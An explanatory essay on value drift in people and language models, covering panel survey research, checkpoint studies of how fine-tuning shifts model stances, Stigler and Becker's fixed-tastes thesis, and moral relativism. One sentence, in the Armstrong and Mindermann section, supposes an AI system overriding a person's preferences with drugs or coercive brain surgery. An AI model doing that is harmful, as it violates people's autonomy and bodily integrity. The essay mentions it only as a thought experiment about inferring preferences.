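One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of those people, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that they had evidence of lasting change for only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample. The true number may be about 37, still under 2 per cent, because the 129 already includes half of any people who really changed. This estimate assumes that everyone who really changed kept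 the new answer and that the rest had an even chance of doing so.

Exceptions included all six items on gay rights, which showed updating in years when leading politicians were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Public opinion on marijuana was also shifting, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute this mainly to younger people replacing older ones. Age also mattered for some items. For example, the evidence of updating on whether other people can be trusted disappeared among people over 30.

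The item with the highest *φ* asked about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. Nearly all of the evidence came from the group first interviewed in 2008, because the presidency changed hands before their second interview. They may have kept the same standards and applied them to a different president. The method can detect that a change lasted, but it can't show that the change was in values.

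In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the three groups separately, giving 536 sets of answers. A settled model fitted best in 71 per cent and an updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Only three items favoured updating in all three groups: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method because buying a gun normally makes a lasting change to a person's answer. Vaisey and Kiley point out that people's answers can still change under a settled model, but the changes tend not to last.

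These results should make Marta's friends more careful. They have observed her only twice, and would need a third observation to rule out a passing mood. Twelve years of choosing A followed by nine of choosing B would have been good evidence that the change lasted.

### Longer studies, and studies of values themselves

Four years is also a short time to look for drift. At a steady 0.02 a year, Marta's weight on strangers falls by only 0.08, a change that misread questions and bad moods could easily hide. A short window also makes it easy to underestimate how much small rates add up. If a different 1 per cent of people made a lasting change on some issue every two years, about 10 per cent would have changed after 20 years.

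Lersch, in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), used panels of up to 36 years and modelled each person's answers as a separate straight line that could rise, fall or stay level. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, this model fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, while the settled model fitted best for 112. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) Even with an average that small, a few people could have changed as much as Marta did.

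Edelmann and colleagues think that the two research groups disagreed less than they seemed to. Both groups had sorted survey questions by whether people's answers changed, but the sorting depends on the size of the sample, the length of the study and the definition of change. A large enough sample followed for long enough will almost always show some change. Edelmann and colleagues therefore measured how much people change, using 609 items from seven surveys in five countries. They set aside temporary fluctuation and divided the remaining variation into lasting differences between people and steady change within each person. Change within people accounted for a median of 9.4 per cent of this variation, and never more than 26 per cent.

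That percentage compares people's changes with their differences from one another, so it doesn't measure the size of anyone's change directly. The same change in Marta would count for less in a country where people disagreed more about charity.

Most of these items concern attitudes and habits. Psychologists who study values more directly often use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, achievement, power and benevolence. In one questionnaire based on the theory, respondents read descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them.

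These studies distinguish the stability of a group's average from the stability of people's order within the group. Suppose three people rate benevolence at 2, 4 and 6. If they later rate it at 3, 5 and 7, the average has risen by a point but their order is the same. Later ratings of 6, 4 and 2 would instead reverse the order and leave the average unchanged. Researchers measure the stability of the order with a correlation, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same relative positions and about 0 if their earlier positions don't help predict their later ones.

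Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people, aged 20 to 28, for eight years and questioned them three times. Across the ten values, the correlation averaged 0.69 between the first and second rounds and 0.77 between the second and third. The average scores for some values also changed. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* quotes the team's conclusion that the findings reveal "substantial stability". They do, but a correlation of 0.69 also leaves room for considerable change, since earlier scores account for only about 48 per cent of the variation in later ones, although some of the rest is measurement error.

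Milfont and colleagues drew the same distinction between order and averages in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, a three-year study in New Zealand. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) questioned 465 students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Two values, power over other people and care for nature, became more important to the students relative to the others.

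The longest-running evidence on older adults comes from Germany. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed a group of highly educated peace activists and a representative sample of the population, for 18 and 26 years according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. They found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life, which they presented as contrary to the consensus among researchers.

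Following the same people matters because one-off surveys are easy to misread. Older Europeans give more weight to tradition and security than younger ones do, perhaps because people change as they age or because the generations grew up in different times. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* explains that a single survey cannot separate these possibilities. It also lists Schwartz's proposed sources of adult value change: upheavals such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement.

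Marta's own priorities changed places, and to see this a researcher has to compare her earlier answers with her later ones. The averages and the order of people describe populations, so they don't show how one person's priorities changed. If everyone her age had moved from strangers to family by the same amount, she would have kept her position relative to them, and the correlation would have been a perfect 1.

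### Comparing versions of a language model

Nobody can question Marta at 20 and Marta at 40 on the same afternoon, but researchers can do something close to this with a language model by saving copies during training and asking each one the same questions. The saved copies don't change, so researchers can question an early one as often as they like and don't have to rely on memory.

Bhatia and colleagues used saved copies to find out which stage of training changes a model's stances. They measured drift as the change in the probability of a stance. They prepared 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from questions that people in 75 countries had written. Each copy answered each question five times. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing, and its labels matched those of human checkers on 92 per cent of a sample of 100.

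Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and much of it happened early. When the researchers trained a small model on real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration got close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. The models shifted toward the stance most common in their training examples, which was neutral in the conversation dataset (about 72 per cent of relevant examples) and supportive in the synthetic dataset (67 per cent). The people who compiled these datasets were mainly trying to teach models to follow instructions.

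The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues report that with standard datasets it changed stances little or not at all, but their own figures are less uniform. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than the 0.15 increase on immigration from fine-tuning on the synthetic dataset.

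The researchers suspected that the standard datasets had small effects because the better and worse answers in them usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. So they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. When they rewarded the supportive answers, one training method raised support on immigration by 0.53, another by 0.15, and a third left it unchanged. The third method penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and when they weakened the penalty, the model drifted more.

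*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) shows how much a count of drift can depend on the criterion. In the study, language models played about 1,200 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each character had an assigned position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The characters held about 4,000 conversations, and each kept a summary of its earlier ones. Another model judged which values each character expressed in its first two conversations and over its whole history.

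Under the strict criterion, a character assigned traditional values had to lean clearly towards tradition, while under the lenient one a balanced position also counted as a match. A character who moved from a traditional leaning to a balanced position had therefore drifted under the strict criterion but not the lenient one.

| Model | Matched assigned values at the start (strict / lenient) | Drifted later (strict / lenient) |
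|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% / 52.5% | 1.9% / 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% / 47.5% | 3.9% / 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% / 37.1% | 6.4% / 2.4% |

The strict criterion produced two to four times as many cases of drift from the same conversations, but it did not change the order of the three models. Measured drift also depends on the starting point. Atif and colleagues measured it from the values a character expressed in its first two conversations. By the strict criterion, more than half of the characters did not express their assigned values even then, so measuring from the assigned values would have made drift look far more common.

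In these conversations the models stayed the same, and only the characters' stored summaries changed. Without the summaries, each character would start again from its original description. This resembles the settled dispositions model, in which events move an answer but not the baseline, whereas the training that Bhatia and colleagues studied moves the baseline itself. Whether a model has changed between two saved copies has a definite answer, because the copies either assign the same probabilities to the possible replies to a given question or they do not. The researcher decides how large a difference to call "drift".

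It is less clear that what differs is a value. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's values as hidden positions that underlie its answers, and infer those positions from the stances it expresses. On Scheffler's account, a stance on immigration is evidence of at most one part of valuing, the belief that something is good. It doesn't show that the model has any feelings about immigration, or that it would act on its stance given the chance.

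Looking inside a model helps only partly. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity which of Schwartz's values are present, and applied it at each turn of ten-turn conversations. One model, Qwen3-14B, moved from self-direction towards security during a conversation, even when nobody had instructed either side to favour one of these values. A probe can pick up information that a model's words don't reveal. But the researchers trained this one on texts labelled for the values they contain, so a high score for security may mean only that the conversation has turned to security.

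Survey answers are also only expressed stances, but researchers usually have other evidence about people. A researcher who doubted Marta's questionnaire could look at her bank statements, or watch her face when she heard about a famine. The closest equivalent for a language model is a test of its behavior, such as the simulated trading job in which Arike and colleagues recorded which stocks a model bought. Such a test provides evidence about motivation, but it doesn't show whether the model feels anything about the goal or regards it as worth pursuing.

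## The view that circumstances change while underlying values stay fixed

Someone who wants a yellow box because they think it holds chocolate will lose interest when they learn it doesn't, but they still like chocolate. Ammann accepted that some apparent changes in values are like this. The third answer to the puzzle is that all of them are. On this view, Marta still wants at 40 what she wanted at 20, and only her situation, skills or information have changed.

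### Stigler and Becker on taste

The boldest statement of this view is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977). The title is a Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will be there next year and are the same for everyone. The usual reading is that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. On Stigler and Becker's view, when people behave differently from one another, or from how they used to, economists should look for a difference in prices or incomes.

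To make this believable, they distinguished what people buy from what people ultimately want. In their model, a household combines goods from shops with its members' time and skill to produce things such as music appreciation or social distinction. People's tastes are for these products. No shop sells them, but each has a *shadow price*, which is the money and time a particular person must spend to produce one more unit.

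Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the late nineteenth century, wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that the man's taste stays the same while he gets better at listening.

Suppose he has ten free hours a week. An hour of other pleasures always yields one unit of them. An hour of music yields a quarter of a unit of appreciation while he is a novice, and four units after years of practice. His tastes are a fixed rule, by which the value of a week is the square root of his units of appreciation plus the square root of his units of other pleasures. (The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before.)

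| Hours of music / other pleasures | Value to the novice | Value to the practised listener |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 8 | √0.5 + √8 = 3.54 | √8 + √8 = 5.66 |
| 5 / 5 | √1.25 + √5 = 3.35 | √20 + √5 = 6.71 |
| 8 / 2 | √2 + √2 = 2.83 | √32 + √2 = 7.07 |

Two hours of music is the best choice for the novice, and eight hours is best later. He chooses by the same rule both times, but the listening time he needs for a unit of appreciation has fallen from four hours to fifteen minutes. A friend who saw only his diary would not know this and would say that he had come to love music.

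Stigler and Becker's full model also includes the skill that listening builds. Because this skill reduces the resources needed to appreciate music later, they subtract that future saving from today's cost. A young novice therefore has a reason to listen more than the present pleasure would justify.

Growing skill doesn't always lead to more listening. A man who wanted half a unit of appreciation a week would need two hours as a novice and seven and a half minutes once skilled. His listening time rises only if he seeks much more appreciation when each unit takes less time.

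Heroin works the opposite way. Taking it makes a person worse at producing euphoria, so the shadow price of euphoria rises. A user who won't settle for much less euphoria then takes more heroin to compensate. Stigler and Becker drew a testable prediction from this, that a tax should have little effect on addicts' use of a harmful addictive good and a large effect on their use of a beneficial one.

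They gave similar explanations of custom, advertising and fashion. Older people keep to old ways because learning new skills takes effort and they have fewer years left to benefit from it. Advertisers change what buyers believe they are getting, whether or not the belief is true. Followers of fashion want social distinction, which a style provides only while it is new.

The approach fits Marta's case almost too easily. Suppose that she has always wanted to be needed. At 20, a unit of help to strangers gives her 0.7 units of being needed, and a unit of good to her family gives her 0.3. At 40, with young children, these rates are reversed. Option A still scores 7.6 at 20 and 4.4 at 40, and option B still scores 4.5 and then 6.5. Her choices are therefore the same as before, though the numbers that were treated as her weights are now treated as rates of production.

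A drawback of this account is that it keeps Marta's values constant by turning her ends into means. In the original story she cared about strangers, but in the new one they were only ever her easiest source of something else.

### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley examines how much of human behaviour fixed tastes can explain. He compares three models that differ in what they allow to change.

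Marta's choice illustrates them if we suppose she is unsure whether the aid programme abroad will work. The post there does strangers 10 units of good if the programme works and 2 if it fails, and her family gets 2 units either way. With weights of 0.7 for strangers and 0.3 for her family, the post is worth 7.6 if the programme works and 2.0 if it fails. She thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of working, so she values the post at 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 6.48. The job near home is worth 4.5.

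- In *classical conditioning*, only her information changes. She learns for certain that the programme has failed, and the value of the post drops to 2.0.
- In *Jeffrey conditioning*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, her underlying beliefs can shift as well, without her becoming certain of anything. A friend comes home from the programme looking discouraged, Marta's estimate falls to 40 per cent, and the value of the post drops to 4.24.
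- In *generalised conditioning*, her fundamental desires can change too. Her estimate stays at 80 per cent but her weights are reversed. The post is now worth 3.92 and the job near home 6.5.

Marta takes the job near home in all three cases. Becker's thesis of fixed tastes can accommodate the first two, in which her fundamental desires stay the same, but not the third. An economist who wants to avoid positing a change in taste can always look for a change in belief that would have had the same effect. Bradley objects that such changes in belief may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence.

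New information can affect more than a person's beliefs, so a change it sets off may not be a change in belief. Suppose Marta hears that a close colleague has died, and for years afterwards has no desire to help anyone. She may have learned nothing about either job from the news. In the classical model, the news could affect her only by changing what she expected from the jobs, so the model would leave out the most important effect the news had on her.

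Bradley's third model describes changes in fundamental desires rigorously, but it doesn't show that such changes happen. Bradley's earlier work, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), had treated preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than as the mechanical output of fixed desires and new information. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticises the model as unrealistic and says that it neglects an important mechanism of change. The model also applies only after some preferences have changed, when it works out how the others must change for the person to remain consistent.

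A better reason to think that fundamental desires change is that they depend on the brain, which many things alter, including heroin. It would be surprising if heroin affected only how efficiently people produce euphoria, and never what they want. Puberty and pregnancy also alter the brain, and they are normal parts of healthy lives. Stigler and Becker's model may match an addict's purchases, but that is no reason to think that changes to the brain leave fundamental desires fixed. Not all economists share their view of music, either. Dietrich (2012), in *Modelling Change in Individual Characteristics*, says that a taste for Mozart changes through listening to Mozart, and that economic models leave such changes out partly because it is unclear how to include them.

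### Living near great wealth

Worley defended an informal version of the view on the EA Forum. He wrote that people who truly care about altruism will keep choosing it "up until the world changes enough that you don't". It is hard to see what could count against this, because the only measure of whether the world has changed enough is whether someone stops choosing altruism.

A commenter answered with a personal example. Living in the San Francisco Bay Area, the commenter saw extreme differences in wealth so often that they no longer caused the same frustration. The feeling had worn off gradually, without the commenter reconsidering the matter, and "value drift" seemed a good name for that.

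Worley replied that the commenter's conditions had changed and that the same values were now expressed differently. He cited the commenter's worry as evidence, because "if your values had really changed you wouldn't be worried."

That may be true of a complete change. Someone who has stopped caring about inequality in every way has little reason to be alarmed about having stopped. But values can change in part. On the dispositional account, valuing something includes a belief, a feeling and a motive. The commenter's feeling had faded, but the belief that inequality is bad remained, and that belief is enough to produce the worry. Similarly, a man who notices that he keeps forgetting names must still have some memory, but his worry doesn't prove that his memory is intact.

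Values can also change gradually. If the weight Marta gives to strangers falls at a steady rate, she first prefers the job near home at 32, when strangers still make up 46 per cent of her concern. She could take the job and feel bad about it for years.

Worry about drift also doesn't always come from the value that seems to be fading. A person may worry because they want to be consistent or are afraid of losing friends who share the cause. If Worley's inference were sound, nobody could notice their own values drifting and mind it, since minding it would prove that their values hadn't drifted.

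Worley has a point about feelings, though. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains without losing any hearing. The commenter's frustration may have been partly a response to an unfamiliar sight, so its loss is weak evidence of how much the commenter cares. The commenter could test this by living somewhere without such extremes for a couple of years and then coming back. If the frustration returned, the surroundings had probably been muting it; otherwise, the change was more lasting than Worley supposed.

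The commenter also asked whether people who feel that they value the welfare of distant strangers, but stop giving money to help them, still value it as much. Worley replied that the commenter seemed to identify with their values, as though they would no longer be themselves if the values were different. That may well be true, but it doesn't really answer the question.

The commenter thought it was beyond dispute that, at the least, they now found it harder to tell what their own values were, with the emotional signal gone. This suggests another way behaviour could change while values stay fixed, because people can be wrong about what they like. Someone who tries a food they expected to hate may start buying it, though only their belief about their own taste has changed. According to the economics paper *Preference Discovery*, many results in psychology and economics show that people are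 bad at predicting what they will enjoy, though they seem fairly good at it when the experience is familiar and immediate.

Perhaps Marta at 20 only thought she would care about work abroad. That could explain why someone took one such post and never took another. It doesn't explain well the version in which she chose the post every year for twelve years, since she would presumably have realized sooner that she didn't care about it.

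### Idealised values as what persists

A commenter on Worley's original post treated people's idealised values, meaning what they would want with full information and after careful reflection, as the fixed point. A good moral argument can change what someone wants now without changing their idealised values, and may bring the two closer together. But a cosmic ray that alters the brain can change what the person would want after reflection, so the commenter counted it as drift.

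A participant in another online discussion proposed making this idea more precise by separating a person's beliefs from the rule that determines which values she would hold given different beliefs. Marta's rule might be to put strangers first if aid works and her family first if it doesn't. If someone convinces her that aid doesn't work, her priorities change because the same rule has a new input, whereas a brain injury might change the rule itself.

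Unlike Stigler and Becker's version, this one allows for real changes in values and excludes only cases of persuasion. That exclusion seems right for many ordinary cases. Few people would say that a doctor who stops prescribing a drug after reading that it harms patients has changed her values.

Worley replied that if "value" is a confused concept, "idealised value" is probably more confused, because it is even further from what actually happens. He suspected that people had constructed it in their reasoning and that it had no clear counterpart in the world, and he was nervous about using it to justify any policy.

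Idealised values are hypothetical, but that is not a defect in itself. A bridge has a breaking load even if nobody ever loads it that heavily, and engineers can estimate that load from the steel using an agreed method. Nobody has a comparable method for idealised values. Two patient friends might each take Marta through the same arguments in a different order and leave her with different priorities, and it is unclear what would make one order correct.

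The brain injury raises a further difficulty, because Marta could also reflect carefully with full information after it, and she would then arrive at the idealised values of the injured Marta. Someone who says that the injury took her away from her values has to start the reflection from the person she was before it, but the idea of idealised values doesn't supply that starting point.

### One record, several explanations

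Suppose two of Marta's friends know that she chose A at 20 and B at 40. The first thinks her values changed, reversing her weights of 0.7 on strangers and 0.3 on family. The second thinks her weights haven't changed, but that she has become cynical about charity and now believes help does strangers only 9/49, or about 18 per cent, of the good she once thought it did.

For an option that appears to offer *H* units of help to strangers and *F* units of good to her family, the second friend's score at 40 is

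0.7 × (9/49)*H* + 0.3*F* = (3/7)(0.3*H* + 0.7*F*).

The expression in the last bracket is the first friend's score. Multiplying every score by 3/7 doesn't change which option scores highest, so both friends predict the same choice for Marta from any pair of jobs, and they could still disagree after watching her choose for another ten years.

The two friends still disagree about what Marta would do if she read a convincing study showing that aid works after all. The second would expect her to go back abroad, and the first would not. But if she stayed at home, that might not settle the disagreement, because the second friend could say that she hadn't really believed the study, or that she believed it and was too tired to act.

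Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of escape is always available. They studied computer programs that try to work out what people want from what they do. In their model, a person has a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. Together these produce a *policy*, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation could not help.

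Even then, every possible reward function fits. The proof takes one line. Whatever wants one cares to attribute to a person, there is a planner that ignores them and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Three of the simplest explanations of Marta's life are therefore these:

- She wants nothing at all, and would have done the same things whatever she had wanted.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
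- She wants, at each moment, to avoid doing what she does, and always fails.

Nobody would believe the three absurd explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. The absurd explanations are very short by this measure, because anyone who has a description of Marta's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce them. A sensible explanation must include a lot of detail about human irrationality, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

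That sensible explanations really are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They have a firmer result about opposites. If someone takes a sensible explanation and reverses both the wants and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. So simplicity can't even tell an observer whether a person wants something or wants its opposite. (Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.)

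People still manage to judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer can't derive these assumptions from observation alone.

Such assumptions would rule out the absurd accounts of Marta, but several believable ones remain. She may have been sensible at both ages and changed her priorities in between. She may have put strangers first all along but given in to pressure from her relatives at 40. Or she may have put her family first all along but been swept up in her friends' enthusiasm at 20. Her friends might call the first drift, the second weakness and the third growing up.

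Even in the cosmic ray case, an observer can deny that values have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that overrides someone's preferences, for example with drugs or coercive brain surgery, so that the person starts to pursue something new. An observer can explain everything the person does by saying either that they now want the new thing, or that they still want what they wanted before but something is preventing them from acting on it.

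This means that a fixed-values account of Marta's life must exist, but such an account exists for every possible life, including the lives of people whose values really do change. Its existence is therefore no evidence that Marta's values stayed the same. For the same reason, the existence of an account on which her values changed is no evidence that they did.

### Whether the thesis still says anything

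The Mises Daily article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which borrows Stigler and Becker's title, makes the obvious objection that the two economists seem to have defined changes in taste out of existence. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that their tastes had changed.

Stigler and Becker insisted that their approach was more than "a simple change in language", since their account of advertising had different implications from the usual one. They admitted that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly, and wanted economists to judge it by how useful its results were. In their conclusion they called it trivial, because it only requires economists to apply standard economics as widely as they can, but also a demanding challenge, because economists who accept it can't give up on a hard problem by announcing that tastes have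 changed.

This is good as advice to economists. Saying that someone's tastes changed explains very little, and a researcher who keeps looking may discover, for example, that followers of fashion want distinction. But advice to keep looking for a change in circumstances doesn't imply that there always is one.

The thesis can be tested in a particular case only if someone can measure the circumstances separately from the values. For the man who listens to more and more music, a researcher could test how well he recognises themes or hears a change of key, without asking whether he enjoys any of it. If his listening rose with his scores on such tests, that would support Stigler and Becker. A critic who hears everything in a symphony and is bored by it would be a problem for them. They could answer that the critic lacks some further skill that appreciation requires, but if the only sign of that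 skill is enjoyment of the music, they are using "skill" to mean taste.

Something similar happens if one describes the options in ever more detail. Going abroad at 20 with no children is a different option from going abroad at 40 with two. If every difference in Marta's situation counts as a difference in the options, she never faces the same choice twice, so by definition she cannot reverse a choice. Her values would then be fixed only in the sense that at 20 she had a settled preference about every situation she would ever be in, and it seems more believable that she changed her mind.

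To get further, an observer needs evidence about how a person arrives at a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only four tens would beat, but Bob is playing as if he has them. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. Two motives that are exact opposites in this hand could lead her to call. Perhaps she wants money, has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, and is ignoring Bob's confidence. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will.

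If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But the observer would have to be confident that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning. This is harder still with a human brain, where nothing has a label. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people would normally decide between the two explanations by watching Alice in other situations, such as one in which she already knew Bob's cards. That works in practice, but only because people interpret what they see using many shared assumptions about human beings.

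Marta's friends can rely on the same assumptions. They can ask her whether she still thinks aid does any good, and compare her answer with what she said at 20. If she thinks it does as much good as ever, and has no obvious reason to lie, the friend who blames cynicism is probably wrong. They can see whether she is unhappy at home and relieved when someone else takes the children for a week, as she might be if her relatives had pushed her into looking after them. When the children leave home and the relatives stop asking, her friends can see whether she applies to go abroad again.

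## The view that drift is relative to a frame, as motion is

Marta's friends could agree that her priorities changed and still disagree about whether she lost anything. The fourth answer to the puzzle is that several of them can be right. A cup on a table in a moving train can be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Both descriptions are correct, and nobody concludes that motion is unreal. On this view, Marta's change was a loss relative to the values she held at 20 and a gain relative to those she held at 40, and there is no further question of which it really was.

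### Harman's comparison

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman used this comparison to explain moral relativism. In *Moral Relativism*, he wrote that there is no absolute motion or rest, but that people can make do with relative motion and rest, and that the same is true of right and wrong. On his view, an act may be right relative to one moral frame of reference and wrong relative to another, but never simply right or wrong.

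In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, a short reply to two critics, Harman described a moral frame as a set of demands that applies to a person only if that person has strong reasons to follow them. An absolutist thinks everyone has strong reasons to follow the same set of demands. To find out which view students held, Harman asked them about Martians who land on Earth, cannot be hurt, and have no reason to avoid harming humans. Some students said it would not be wrong for these Martians to harm people, which Harman took as a sign of relativism. Others insisted that the Martians must have a moral reason not to, even if they had no selfish one, and Harman took this as strong evidence that these students were not relativists.

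So Harman would not let an observer assess Marta by just any standards. A demand to put strangers first may have applied to her at 20, when she had strong reasons to follow it, but not at 40, if she no longer had those reasons. Motion is different, because a physicist can describe the cup from any frame.

It also matters whose frame is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that some relativists use the standards of the person judging, and others use those of the person being judged. In a case of drift, even the second rule leaves a choice between two sets of standards, because Marta had different standards when she took the post abroad than when she turned it down.

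### Witches and simultaneity

The philosopher Paul Boghossian doubts that people who have given up on absolute facts can always turn to relativism. Boghossian (2011) points out in *The Maze of Moral Relativism* that when people stopped believing in witches, they did not become relativists about witches but stopped talking about them, except to describe what others had believed or what children pretend to be.

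Einstein's discovery about simultaneity had a different result. Suppose a man in the middle of a moving railway car sends a flash of light towards each end. He judges that both flashes arrive at the same moment. A woman on the platform judges that the backward flash arrives first, because the rear wall is moving towards it. Neither judgment is more correct than the other. Physicists dropped the idea that two distant events can be simultaneous regardless of frame, but they kept "simultaneous relative to a frame", which serves many of the same purposes.

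Boghossian tests whether a relative notion can replace an absolute one. "Simultaneous relative to a frame" can replace "simultaneous" because it is still a kind of simultaneity, but "a witch according to the people of Salem" describes a belief, not a kind of witch. Boghossian thinks that relative versions of right and wrong fail in the same way. Someone who says that eating beef is wrong is telling people not to eat it, but even someone who eats beef can agree that it is wrong by the Hindu moral code. Boghossian concludes that if there are no absolute facts about right and wrong, the result is nihilism, and we should give up the word "wrong" as we gave up "witch".

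Boghossian's *What is Relativism?* traces the trouble to the structure of the two claims. "The Earth moves relative to the Sun" replaces the idea of simply moving with a relation between two bodies. "Stealing is wrong by code M", on the usual reading, means that code M implies that stealing is wrong, so it still contains the idea of something being simply wrong. If nothing is simply wrong, then the general statements that make up the code are also untrue, and it is hard to see why anyone should follow this code rather than another they consider equally untrue.

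A relativist could try to avoid this problem by treating a moral code as a list of commands, such as "Don't steal!", which are neither true nor false. Boghossian replies that "stealing is wrong" would then be a command too. It would make no claim about absolute facts, so the relativist would have nothing to correct.

Another way out is to say that right and wrong depend on circumstances. In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian accepts that they often do. Whether a driver should stop for a stranded motorist depends on the hour, who else is around and whether the driver has an emergency too, but this assumes a rule about when to stop that holds for everyone. Similarly, a friend who thinks that young single people should put strangers first and that parents should put their children first would approve of Marta at both ages. That friend is not a relativist, because they are applying one standard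 to two situations.

Harman answers objections of this kind by comparing moral judgements to ordinary talk about motion. Long before Galileo, people could tell whether a cart was moving. They were judging its motion relative to the ground without knowing it, and they were usually right. It would be odd to call all their statements false because they lacked the theory. If Jill, on Saturn, says that Harman is moving, her remark is true in her frame, though Harman, sitting in a chair on Earth, would not say it of himself. Harman proposes treating moral judgements the same way. People usually make them in response to some framework that is salient to them, whether or not they realise it.

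Harman had also said that it would be "mean-spirited" to conclude that our ancestors were wrong about so much. Boghossian replies that our ancestors also said the soul leaves the body at death. We could interpret this as a true claim that the person loses consciousness, but Boghossian thinks that would be absurd, because our ancestors meant that something non-physical departs.

Drift is an easier case for the relativist than wrongness is. Boghossian observes that people could use "moves" for centuries without knowing that it requires a frame, but that every competent speaker knows "to the left of" requires a point of view. "Drift" is closer to "to the left of". A boat drifts from its mooring, and anyone who says that Marta's values have drifted should be able to say what they drifted from. If the answer is "what she valued at 20", this relative claim explains why her old friends feel that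 they have lost an ally, and it lets us predict that she will refuse the next post abroad. By Boghossian's own test, then, this part of the concept of drift is worth keeping.

The suggestion that the change is unwelcome is harder to support. Marta at 40 can agree that she is worse by her younger self's standards without regretting it, just as the steak eater can agree that eating beef is wrong by the Hindu code. Her friends want to tell her that she has gone wrong, but the relative claim doesn't imply that.

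### What people can say to one another across frames

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2015), J. David Velleman, another American philosopher, tries to explain how a relative claim could still guide what someone does. He takes an idea from the philosopher John Perry about words such as "I", "here" and "now". Directions, for example, guide people because they leave the point of view unstated. Suppose Velleman is walking down Fifth Avenue in New York and asks the way to Washington Square. A passer-by says, "It's straight ahead." The fact behind this answer is that the square lies straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on a certain day. Spelling that out would help Velleman only if he knew who he was and what time it was.

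Velleman thinks moral statements work the same way. A member of a community who says "that is wrong" means roughly "that is wrong for us", and the remark guides the other members. An anthropologist who writes that the practice is wrong for members of that community states the same fact, but guides nobody. On this account, Boghossian was right that the anthropologist's sentence guides nobody, but wrong to conclude that the fact it states cannot guide anyone.

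Marta at 40 might say to herself, "My family comes first," and act on it. An outsider who says that family comes first for Marta at 40 is only describing her. The two sentences can express the same fact, but only the first helps her decide between the jobs.

According to Velleman, such guidance gets its force from the need to live with other people. People can deal with one another only if they can quickly guess what others feel and intend, so the members of a community converge on what they admire, resent and take seriously. In Velleman's example, people in Greenwich Village admire scholars whose work is widely cited. Their shared habit of admiring scholars is the frame within which a scholar's work counts as a reason for admiration. The habit is not itself such a reason, much as the Earth's gravity makes a rock heavy without adding anything to the rock.

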